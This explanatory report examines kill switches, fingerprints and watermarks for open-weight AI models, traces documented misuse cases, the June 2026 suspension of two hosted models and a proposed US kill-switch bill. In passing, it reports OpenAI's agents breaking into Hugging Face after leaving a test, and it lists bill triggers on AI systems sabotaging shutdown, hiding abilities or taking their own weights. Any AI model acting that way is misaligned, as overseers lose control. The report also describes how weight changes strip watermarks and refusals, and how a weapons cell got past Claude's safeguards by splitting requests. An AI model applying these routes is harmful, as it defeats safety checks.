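# Kill switches and digital fingerprints for open-weight AI models

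## What open weights are, and what stopping or tracing them would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. The developer may also publish the code and training data. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through servers controlled by its developer or another provider.

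The difference matters most when a model turns out to have a serious fault after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, every existing copy would still work.

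Many users want models that are outside the provider's control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among the benefits that no data goes back to the provider and that no provider can change or retire a model people rely on. A kill switch, meaning any way for someone other than the user to stop a model from running, would therefore take away part of what people chose the model for. Defenders who rely on open-weight models would lose out too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked its reverse engineering.

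### The file and the program that runs it

A downloaded model consists mostly of very large tables of numbers. Each table has a name and a shape, which determine where it fits in the network. Small companion files hold the settings, such as the number of layers, and a vocabulary that assigns a number to each short piece of text. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 140 gigabytes.

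To run the model, the user needs a separate program, and several good ones are free. The program loads the tables into memory, turns the user's prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the tables, layer by layer. This gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program picks one piece, adds it to the prompt and starts again. Once the download finishes, none of this needs an internet connection.

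The weights cannot send information back to the developer, because running them only produces more numbers, and only a program can open a network connection. However, certain older file formats can hold executable code next to the numbers, and some models ship with their own loading code, so opening an untrusted model can run somebody else's program. Newer formats hold only data. A user may also connect a model to tools such as a web browser, and a developer could in principle train the model to produce a request to a particular address. But the surrounding program has to carry out that request, and the user controls the program and can block the request.

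Weights can encode trained behaviours, such as declining certain requests or failing on a particular input. Any kill switch or fingerprint that has to work on an offline copy must be either a trained behaviour or part of the hardware.

### What users do to weights

People often alter published weights, mostly for innocent reasons. Suppose a developer marks a model by raising one of its weights from 0.7431 to 0.7451.

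- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A law firm might fine-tune the model on its own contracts, which shifts a great many weights slightly. This one might end up at 0.7428, with the nudge lost in the drift.
- Model merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one, often by averaging. If a hobbyist averages the marked model with an unmarked relative whose weight is still 0.7431, the result is 0.7441 and half the nudge has gone.
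- Quantization stores weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. If the new format allows only steps of 0.05, then 0.7431 and 0.7451 both become 0.75. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 140-gigabyte model to about 35.

A real mark would spread across a huge number of weights, or across the model's behaviour, so it would not vanish as easily as this. But Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) made watermarks undetectable, and they note that no standard test covers several such changes in a row.

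Those users may not have meant to remove anything, but someone trying to remove a safeguard can choose the changes that damage it most. Fine-tuning can already remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

### Three tracing problems

Attribution can mean linking an output to a model, a copy to its origin, or a use to a person. Each needs different evidence, and success at one may help very little with the others.

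An investigator trying to link an output to a model often has only the output itself, which may be text, an image or code. The usual proposal is a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's outputs that a key holder can detect. The provider of a hosted model can add the pattern on its own server as the program picks each word. Users of an open-weight model control that program and can switch the watermarking step off, as Casper and colleagues point out. The pattern therefore has to come from the weights themselves.

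A fingerprint is a feature of a model that identifies it or its descendants, so it can link a copy to its origin. It may be a natural by-product of the original training, or the developer may insert it. Researchers often call an inserted fingerprint a "model watermark", which is different from a watermark in a model's outputs. Casper and colleagues report that testing whether two models came from independent training runs takes little computation. But mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of these tests, and existing methods do not handle merged models, which have more than one parent.

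A copy mark is a fingerprint that differs for each recipient, so a developer can trace a leaked copy to the person or organization that received it. This can help when a developer gives a model to a few partners before release. It doesn't help with an ordinary public download, where everyone gets the same file.

Linking a use to a person is a different problem, because nothing in the weights identifies who is running them. The provider of a hosted model has accounts, payment details and logs. According to CBS News, Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. An offline copy leaves records, if any, only on the user's own machine. Even if investigators proved that a piece of malware came from a particular open-weight model, they would only have shown that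 the attacker used a file that millions of other people also have.

### Three places to interrupt use

A developer can try to build a kill switch into the weights by training the model to disable itself under some condition. Of the options, only this one is part of every copy. But the developer has to build it before release, and it has to survive everything described in the previous sections, including an owner who tries to remove it.

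Hosting services are a more ordinary point of control. Many people rent access to open-weight models because the largest ones need expensive machines. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer them. A host can close an account or drop a model, and the government-ordered suspension of June 2026 cut off a hosted model in this way. But if a model's weights are open, the customer can move to another host or run it on a private machine. Hugging Face or the developer can also take down the download page. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, this can slow a model's spread but cannot undo the release.

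The remaining place to control a model is the hardware, since a chip could in principle be built to run only authorised models. Casper and colleagues discuss one version, hardware locking, which ties a model to specific secure machines. They expect it to help only in niche applications, because it needs specialised equipment. They also observe that a model locked this way is not open-weight in the usual sense, since its users cannot run it independently. Locking would not stop the use of unlocked copies already in circulation, unless chips rejected them.

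### Who has the copy, and what an investigator can see

Investigators have white-box access to a model if they can inspect its weights and internal activity, and black-box access if they can only send it questions and read its answers. With open weights, they always have white-box access to the published original, which anyone can download. They usually don't have the suspect's altered copy, and how they might get it depends on who the suspect is.

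An ordinary user can run an open-weight model on a gaming computer or a rented account. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. If the user rents, the host has records that a court can demand. If the model runs at home, investigators have no access until they identify the user by other means and seize the computer. They may then get everything on it, including the weights and any conversations the software saved.

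A company hiding a copied model is in nearly the opposite position. It might sell a chatbot as its own work when the underlying model was stolen or used in breach of a licence. The company's identity is known, and anyone can get black-box access by signing up as a customer. White-box access probably requires a lawsuit or a regulator's order, unless the company publishes its weights. Fingerprints have most to offer here, because the open question is where the model came from. The company also has a reason not to disguise the model too heavily, because large changes risk spoiling the product.

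Investigators pursuing a criminal group often start with less than black-box access. They have phishing messages, malicious code and perhaps a script left on a victim's server, but they cannot query the model that produced them. The group can run its copy on machines rented under false names. The investigators' position improves if police seize a server, or if the group sells access to other criminals, because an undercover buyer can then query the model. Until then, the useful evidence is mostly the same as in any cybercrime case, such as payments, network addresses and the group's mistakes.

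A state with its own engineers can keep the model on its own hardware and in its own jurisdiction, where foreign court orders have no force. Without espionage or a defector, investigators elsewhere will see little more than the model's outputs. Such a state also has the staff and computing power to search for marks and remove them with further training, and it might plant marks that point to someone else. A safeguard that inconveniences an ordinary user may barely hinder a state, so anyone who claims that a switch or mark "works" has to say whom it works against.

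### How far open models trail, and who makes them

How much this matters depends on what the best open-weight models can do. The usual measure is lag, the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's best open one.

On general ability, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. That equals 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scores 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at around three months, so the gap has not been closing on this measure.

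Hacking ability is more relevant to hostile use, and there the lag looks longer. AISI's July 2026 analysis puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full ability, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

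By October a stronger open model, GLM-5.3, was out. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's own cyber index to place it level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say it is strong at building complete exploits, five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could do this autonomously. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their interval is not far from Barry's.

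A lag of a few months can still mean a wide difference in ability. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, another leading open model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows results on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. The gap is probably wide because closed models improved sharply in April, when AISI saw some of the largest gains since its testing began in 2023, and Kimi K3 had not yet made a similar gain.

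*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate, using a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier; the open-model lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so the lag behind laboratories' private models may be greater. Together, these estimates suggest that open models lag by three or four months in general ability and perhaps four to seven in hacking.

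The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. They include Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's (also known as Zhipu) GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek's models of the same name. American developers of open-weight models include Amazon, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, and LG develops them in South Korea. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the most-downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading developers for safeguards suited to open weights. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance or of any technique for tracing a model's origin, though the developers may have done such work without reporting it.

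## Hostile uses of open-weight models, and how they came to light

Few hostile uses of open-weight models are publicly documented, and most came to light because of something the users did. ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot, became known because its makers wrote a paper about it.

### ChatBIT and Meta's licence

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on a military chatbot built from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang (2024), describes how the team fine-tuned an early 13-billion-weight version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted the chatbot to process intelligence and answer questions from people making operational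 decisions, and they hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command.

It's hard to say how good ChatBIT was, because nobody outside the project seems to have tested it. The researchers claimed that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of pieces of text used to train a large model. That comparison is a bit misleading, because Meta had already done the expensive general training, and fine-tuning normally needs far less data.

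Meta's licence prohibited using Llama for military purposes, warfare or espionage, and a Meta policy director told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. To enforce the licence, Meta would have had to discover the breach and then win a case against a Chinese military academy in a court that the academy would obey. Even winning would not have removed the model from the academy's computers. Such a licence may restrain a company with business to lose in the United States, but it evidently did not deter these researchers, who named Llama openly. It also did not deter two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a firm that the US government links to the PLA, who described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

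Reuters could not confirm how much computing power ChatBIT had, and it's unclear where the model ran. Meta could not see or interrupt the work unless the researchers used its servers. The base model was known because the paper named it, not because of a fingerprint or watermark. If the researchers had not disclosed it, a fingerprint would have helped only once an outsider had white-box or black-box access to ChatBIT.

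### LameHug, a model reached through a host

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails that appeared to come from ministry officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), the senders had taken over real email accounts and were writing to executive government authorities. Security Affairs' *LameHug* describes the attachment as a compressed file disguised as a ministry document and containing an information-stealing program. A week later, CERT-UA published an alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), attributing the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored group also known as Fancy Bear.

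The LameHug malware carried ordinary-language descriptions of the commands it would run on a victim's computer, rather than the commands themselves, as most malware of this type does. It sent these descriptions to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, which returned commands for surveying the machine and collecting its files. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists it as the first known malware to build a language model into an attack in this way.

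LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, an interface that lets programs send requests to each other over the internet, so the attackers did not run the model themselves. Alibaba had no part in these requests and could not have seen them. But a service like Hugging Face's normally requires an access token, a secret string that ties each request to an account. Any logs Hugging Face kept could have shown when and from where the account was opened, and how often the malware sent requests. The network addresses on those requests would mostly have belonged to infected computers, so they would have helped CERT-UA find victims more than attackers.

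The host could also have revoked LameHug's token, cutting off every copy of the malware that relied on it. This would have been a limited kill switch, stopping one customer's access while Qwen kept running for everyone else. The attackers could then have sent out a new version with a fresh token or run Qwen on their own server. In this case, the emails exposed the operation before any host did.

Tokens can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its closed Claude models, describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners and blended in with their traffic. The same trick would work against a service that hosts open-weight models. An account record is a good lead, but investigators have to check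 whether the account holder is another victim.

Identifying the model in LameHug did not require a fingerprint or watermark. A program that requests a model through an API has to name it, so anyone who can take the malware apart can read the name.

### PromptLock, a model that needs no host

In August 2025 the security company ESET found a program called PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for analysis. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* dates the discovery to 25 August. ESET announced the program the next day as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks or steals files and demands payment). Infosecurity Magazine reported that PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. The model wrote small scripts, which PromptLock ran on the infected computer.

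ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and described it as a proof of concept or unfinished work. SecurityWeek added that the function for destroying files did not seem to exist yet, and that an attack would need conditions that are rare on ordinary networks, including a running copy of Ollama. ESET learned two days after its announcement that the program was a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* credits the program to the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University.

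*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could carry out an attack from start to finish without a human operator. The program contains written instructions for the model instead of finished malicious code. The model surveys the computer, picks out valuable files, writes the code that acts on them and composes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own documents. Because it writes fresh code each time, security software that looks for known malicious code has little to match. The researchers assumed the attacker had already got into the machine, and they left out several things a real criminal would need, such as a way to spread across a network.

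They gave two reasons for testing only open models. Cloud providers block requests related to ransomware, and may revoke the user's API key or suspend the account. And anyone with ordinary hardware can repeat the attack using an open model, without relying on another company. So they chose open models partly to avoid the kind of control that Hugging Face had over LameHug.

A criminal who avoids a host still leaves some traces. Even at 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-20b takes up about 10 gigabytes, which makes it awkward to sneak onto a victim's computer. Raz and colleagues assumed that the infected machine would contact a model over the internet. If the criminal ran that model on a rented server, the victim's defenders could notice the network traffic, and the police could seize the server. But OpenAI would have no account to close or requests to inspect.

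ESET had the program and knew exactly which model it used, but did not know that the program was university research. A fingerprint, or a watermark in the generated scripts, would only have confirmed which model it was.

### Self-hosted models in real operations

CopyCop is a better example of actual harm. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes it as a Kremlin-supported network of over 300 fake news websites, led by John Mark Dougan, a fugitive from the United States. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, presents evidence that the network generates content on its own machines with models based on Meta's Llama 3. In its full analysis, Recorded Future (2025) identified two "uncensored" versions, altered to stop refusing requests, as the ones "likely"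 in use. Both have only 8 billion weights, so a good gaming computer could run them.

Anthropic found a similar business running on Claude, with about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The sites shared web hosting, and on one day in September 2025 they posted nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Outside investigators could have spotted these clues, and could look for the same ones in CopyCop. But Anthropic also had the operator's instructions, which included rewriting a single story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It traced the work to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and banned it. Meta had no comparable records of CopyCop's use of Llama and no account to ban.

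The articles are public, so a watermark that survived the removal of the model's refusals might have supported a firmer conclusion than "likely."

The strongest cases from 2026 are in the same Anthropic report and are known because the people involved also used Claude. One is Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic believes a consultant in Bamako built it, with Claude doing most of the software engineering. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators, with roughly 25 million SIM cards, and uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. The finished platform runs on the customer's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the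 deployed platform.

In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the researcher to several institutions, including the academy behind ChatBIT. The researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic banned the linked accounts but had no control over the internal model.

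Anthropic doesn't name the local models in either case, so we can only infer that they had open weights. The inference is fairly safe for Lakana 360, because a lone consultant is unlikely to have trained a capable language model from scratch. It is weaker for the Chinese case, because a military research institution might have its own private model. Anthropic doesn't mention a fingerprint or watermark in its account of either case.

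In both projects, the developers used a closed model to help write the software and connected a local model to it. This makes the lag between open and closed models less reassuring. Someone who gets enough help from a leading hosted model while building a system may need only a modest local model to run it, and the provider can no longer cut them off from about the time the system goes into use.

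### A closed model for comparison: the Yemen weapons cell

Anthropic's account of a weapons cell in northern Yemen is the clearest example of how much a provider can learn from its own records. The National identifies the group as the Houthis, though Anthropic does not. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human engineers to develop the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

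Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests. The cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. Raz and colleagues had similarly given the model in PromptLock one task at a time, and it refused only occasionally. Anthropic, however, had records of many sessions and could read them together.

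The records showed that the cell fired a guided rocket in a field test and that its members returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An outside observer might have learned of the launch, but would probably not have known what the engineers thought had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to government and industry partners.

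By then the cell had built a set of simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. Anthropic could no longer see what the cell did with them. Its view of the wider weapons programme had always been limited, and it found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. David Reis of Alice, an AI security company, told The National that once something goes offline, "platforms or any kind of investigators lose track".

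The cell's offline tools were ordinary simulation software, and Anthropic does not report that the cell had a local AI model. The ban therefore ended the cell's access to AI engineering help but left it with the tools it had built. If the cell had run a capable open-weight model on its own computers, it would have kept an AI assistant too, and Anthropic would not have learned of the next failed test.

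Even with a closed model, a ban doesn't reliably keep out a determined user. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and later changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Control over accounts still let Anthropic delay the operator somewhat and gather a good deal of information.

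### What the known cases leave out

None of these investigations began with someone detecting an open-weight model in use. ChatBIT's makers published their work, LameHug's targets reported strange emails, PromptLock was found on a malware website, and CopyCop's output was meant to be public. The Malian and Chinese projects were discovered through Claude accounts. Someone who runs a model at home, keeps the results private and never uses a hosted service would probably not appear in this sample.

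The missing cases probably include the simplest kind of misuse, in which a criminal has a local model write malware, checks the code and sends it out. The victim would receive a program with nothing in it to show that a model had helped. LameHug and PromptLock stand out because they call a model during the attack, which leaves the model's name in the program. A phishing email drafted offline, or research into a target, would also show no sign of the model.

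Limited evidence from outside these investigations also suggests that such use exists. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also mentions a cybercrime forum where a user who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a tool that removes a model's refusals. Both examples come from online posts, and nobody has shown what the people involved went on to do.

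Some errors instead exaggerate hostile use. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, though nobody used the prototype, PromptLock, maliciously. A careless count of such entries would include a laboratory exercise as an attack. Security companies also gain publicity from announcing the first malware of a new type. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, and states that they are not typical of misuse.

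The sample of known cases is badly skewed towards people who publish, attack well-defended targets or also use a closed model, and nobody can correct for this without knowing how many cases are missing. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that hostile use is rare, and it can't support an estimate of how common hostile use is.

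## Shutting down a hosted model in June 2026, and the bill that followed

When Anthropic banned the Malian consultant and the Yemeni weapons cell, other customers kept their access to Claude. But in response to a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026, Anthropic within hours disabled its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to every copy.

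### From the order to the return of access

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

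Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes his demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

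Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not bar from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the seriousness of the bypass. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow flaw that exposed minor vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but government testers with the Amazon report could have checked it fairly easily.

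Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring it to users worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) also reported Fable 5's return. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the Amazon technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

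### Why the order was enforceable

Because both models were hosted, Anthropic could stop all use by refusing requests, without finding users or accessing their computers. The suspension also covered customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The government needed no technical access of its own because American courts had authority over a company that could turn the models off.

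Commerce could issue the order quickly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming the buyers of concern. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

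The order's legality is much less clear. Commerce had to treat answering a foreigner's prompt as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

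Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, which rests on distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a hosted model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so some of the original's ability goes abroad. The essay replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Anthropic had obeyed it on the first evening, so the legal doubts did not affect the shutdown.

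The same letter could not have recalled an open-weight model, and export law also exempts software that is already widely available. Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, the versions before and after K2.7, are both open-weight. If K2.7's weights are also public, then on Anthropic's account no order to any company could have withdrawn the ability that alarmed the government. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

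### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

One of the four was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June shutdown, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law", and to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

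The text on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), defines a covered company as one that meets all of these requirements:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
- It offers that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

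A covered AI system is one whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies only if both money thresholds are met, so a laboratory that used $300 million of computing power to develop a model but earned only $200 million from it last year would be outside the bill.

A single sentence in the bill exempts any entity that operates a covered system, or makes one available to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". Because of the word "only", a release that permits commercial use would not qualify, and most businesses that release open weights want other businesses to build on them. The exemption is also loosely drafted. Taken literally, it would fully exempt a company that offered one covered model for non-commercial use only, even if the company sold another. A court would probably reject that reading,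 but Congress could easily rule it out.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. One factor for the Secretary to weigh is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". This is the bill's only reference to how developers release weights, and it doesn't specify whether publishing them should make coverage more or less likely.

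### Duties, triggers and penalties

A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would operate the switch, and the government would have no direct access to the company's servers. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

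The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
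- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Events during structured testing do not count.

Most of these triggers concern a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it, so they are poorly suited to a hostile user whose model does what he asks. The damage trigger might still apply, since the developer presumably didn't intend the attack, but only after ten deaths or $100 million in losses. The Yemeni weapons cell would not have met that threshold, based on the evidence Anthropic published.

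The June case probably wouldn't have met it either. Amazon's researchers, not the model, had bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the Hugging Face breach, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as a form of structured testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's agents had left theirs. Even so, his office's claim that the bill addresses both incidents looks too strong.

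Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

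Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so defying an order could cost it over 14 times that amount each day.

### What the bill could mean for open weights

The bill probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights. A download hands over the model itself, which is hard to describe as a mechanism similar to a hosted service, and free downloads bring in no direct revenue. The bill would cover a developer that also sells hosted access to the same model, if it met both money thresholds. It could also cover a cloud company that hosts somebody else's open model, because a covered company doesn't have to have trained the system.

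The bill does not define "shut down", and what these companies would have to do depends largely on its meaning. On a narrow reading, a developer would stop its own hosted service, close accounts and perhaps remove the download page. It could do this within hours, as Anthropic did, but private copies would keep running. The bill's wording gives this reading some support, because the duty to stop a system answering requests refers to a system "of such covered entity".

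On a broad reading, the developer would have to be able to stop every copy, which no developer can do today for weights it has already published. A covered company could comply only by not publishing weights, so the bill would amount to a ban on open releases by the largest firms until someone built a lasting switch into the weights or the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one such switch, chips that require an operating licence. Congress seems unlikely to impose such a ban by leaving a term undefined. The narrow reading is more plausible, but it would leave the government with no power over the copies that matter most in hostile use.

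The bill applies to foreign companies as well as American ones, but a fine is a serious threat only to a firm with assets or customers that US courts can reach. This also limits the bill's effect because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

### How California dealt with the same problem

A California bill from two years earlier, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." This requirement applied only to training runs, models and altered versions that the developer controlled, so it excluded copies outside the developer's control.

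An earlier amendment, reproduced in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, was more explicit. It limited a full shutdown to machines in the "custody, control, or possession" of those required to carry it out. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that the developer grants without discretion or separate negotiation, which is how open-weight licences normally work. Opponents still attacked the bill's supposed reach. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the scope of the "kill switch" among the four most significant points they misrepresented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*).

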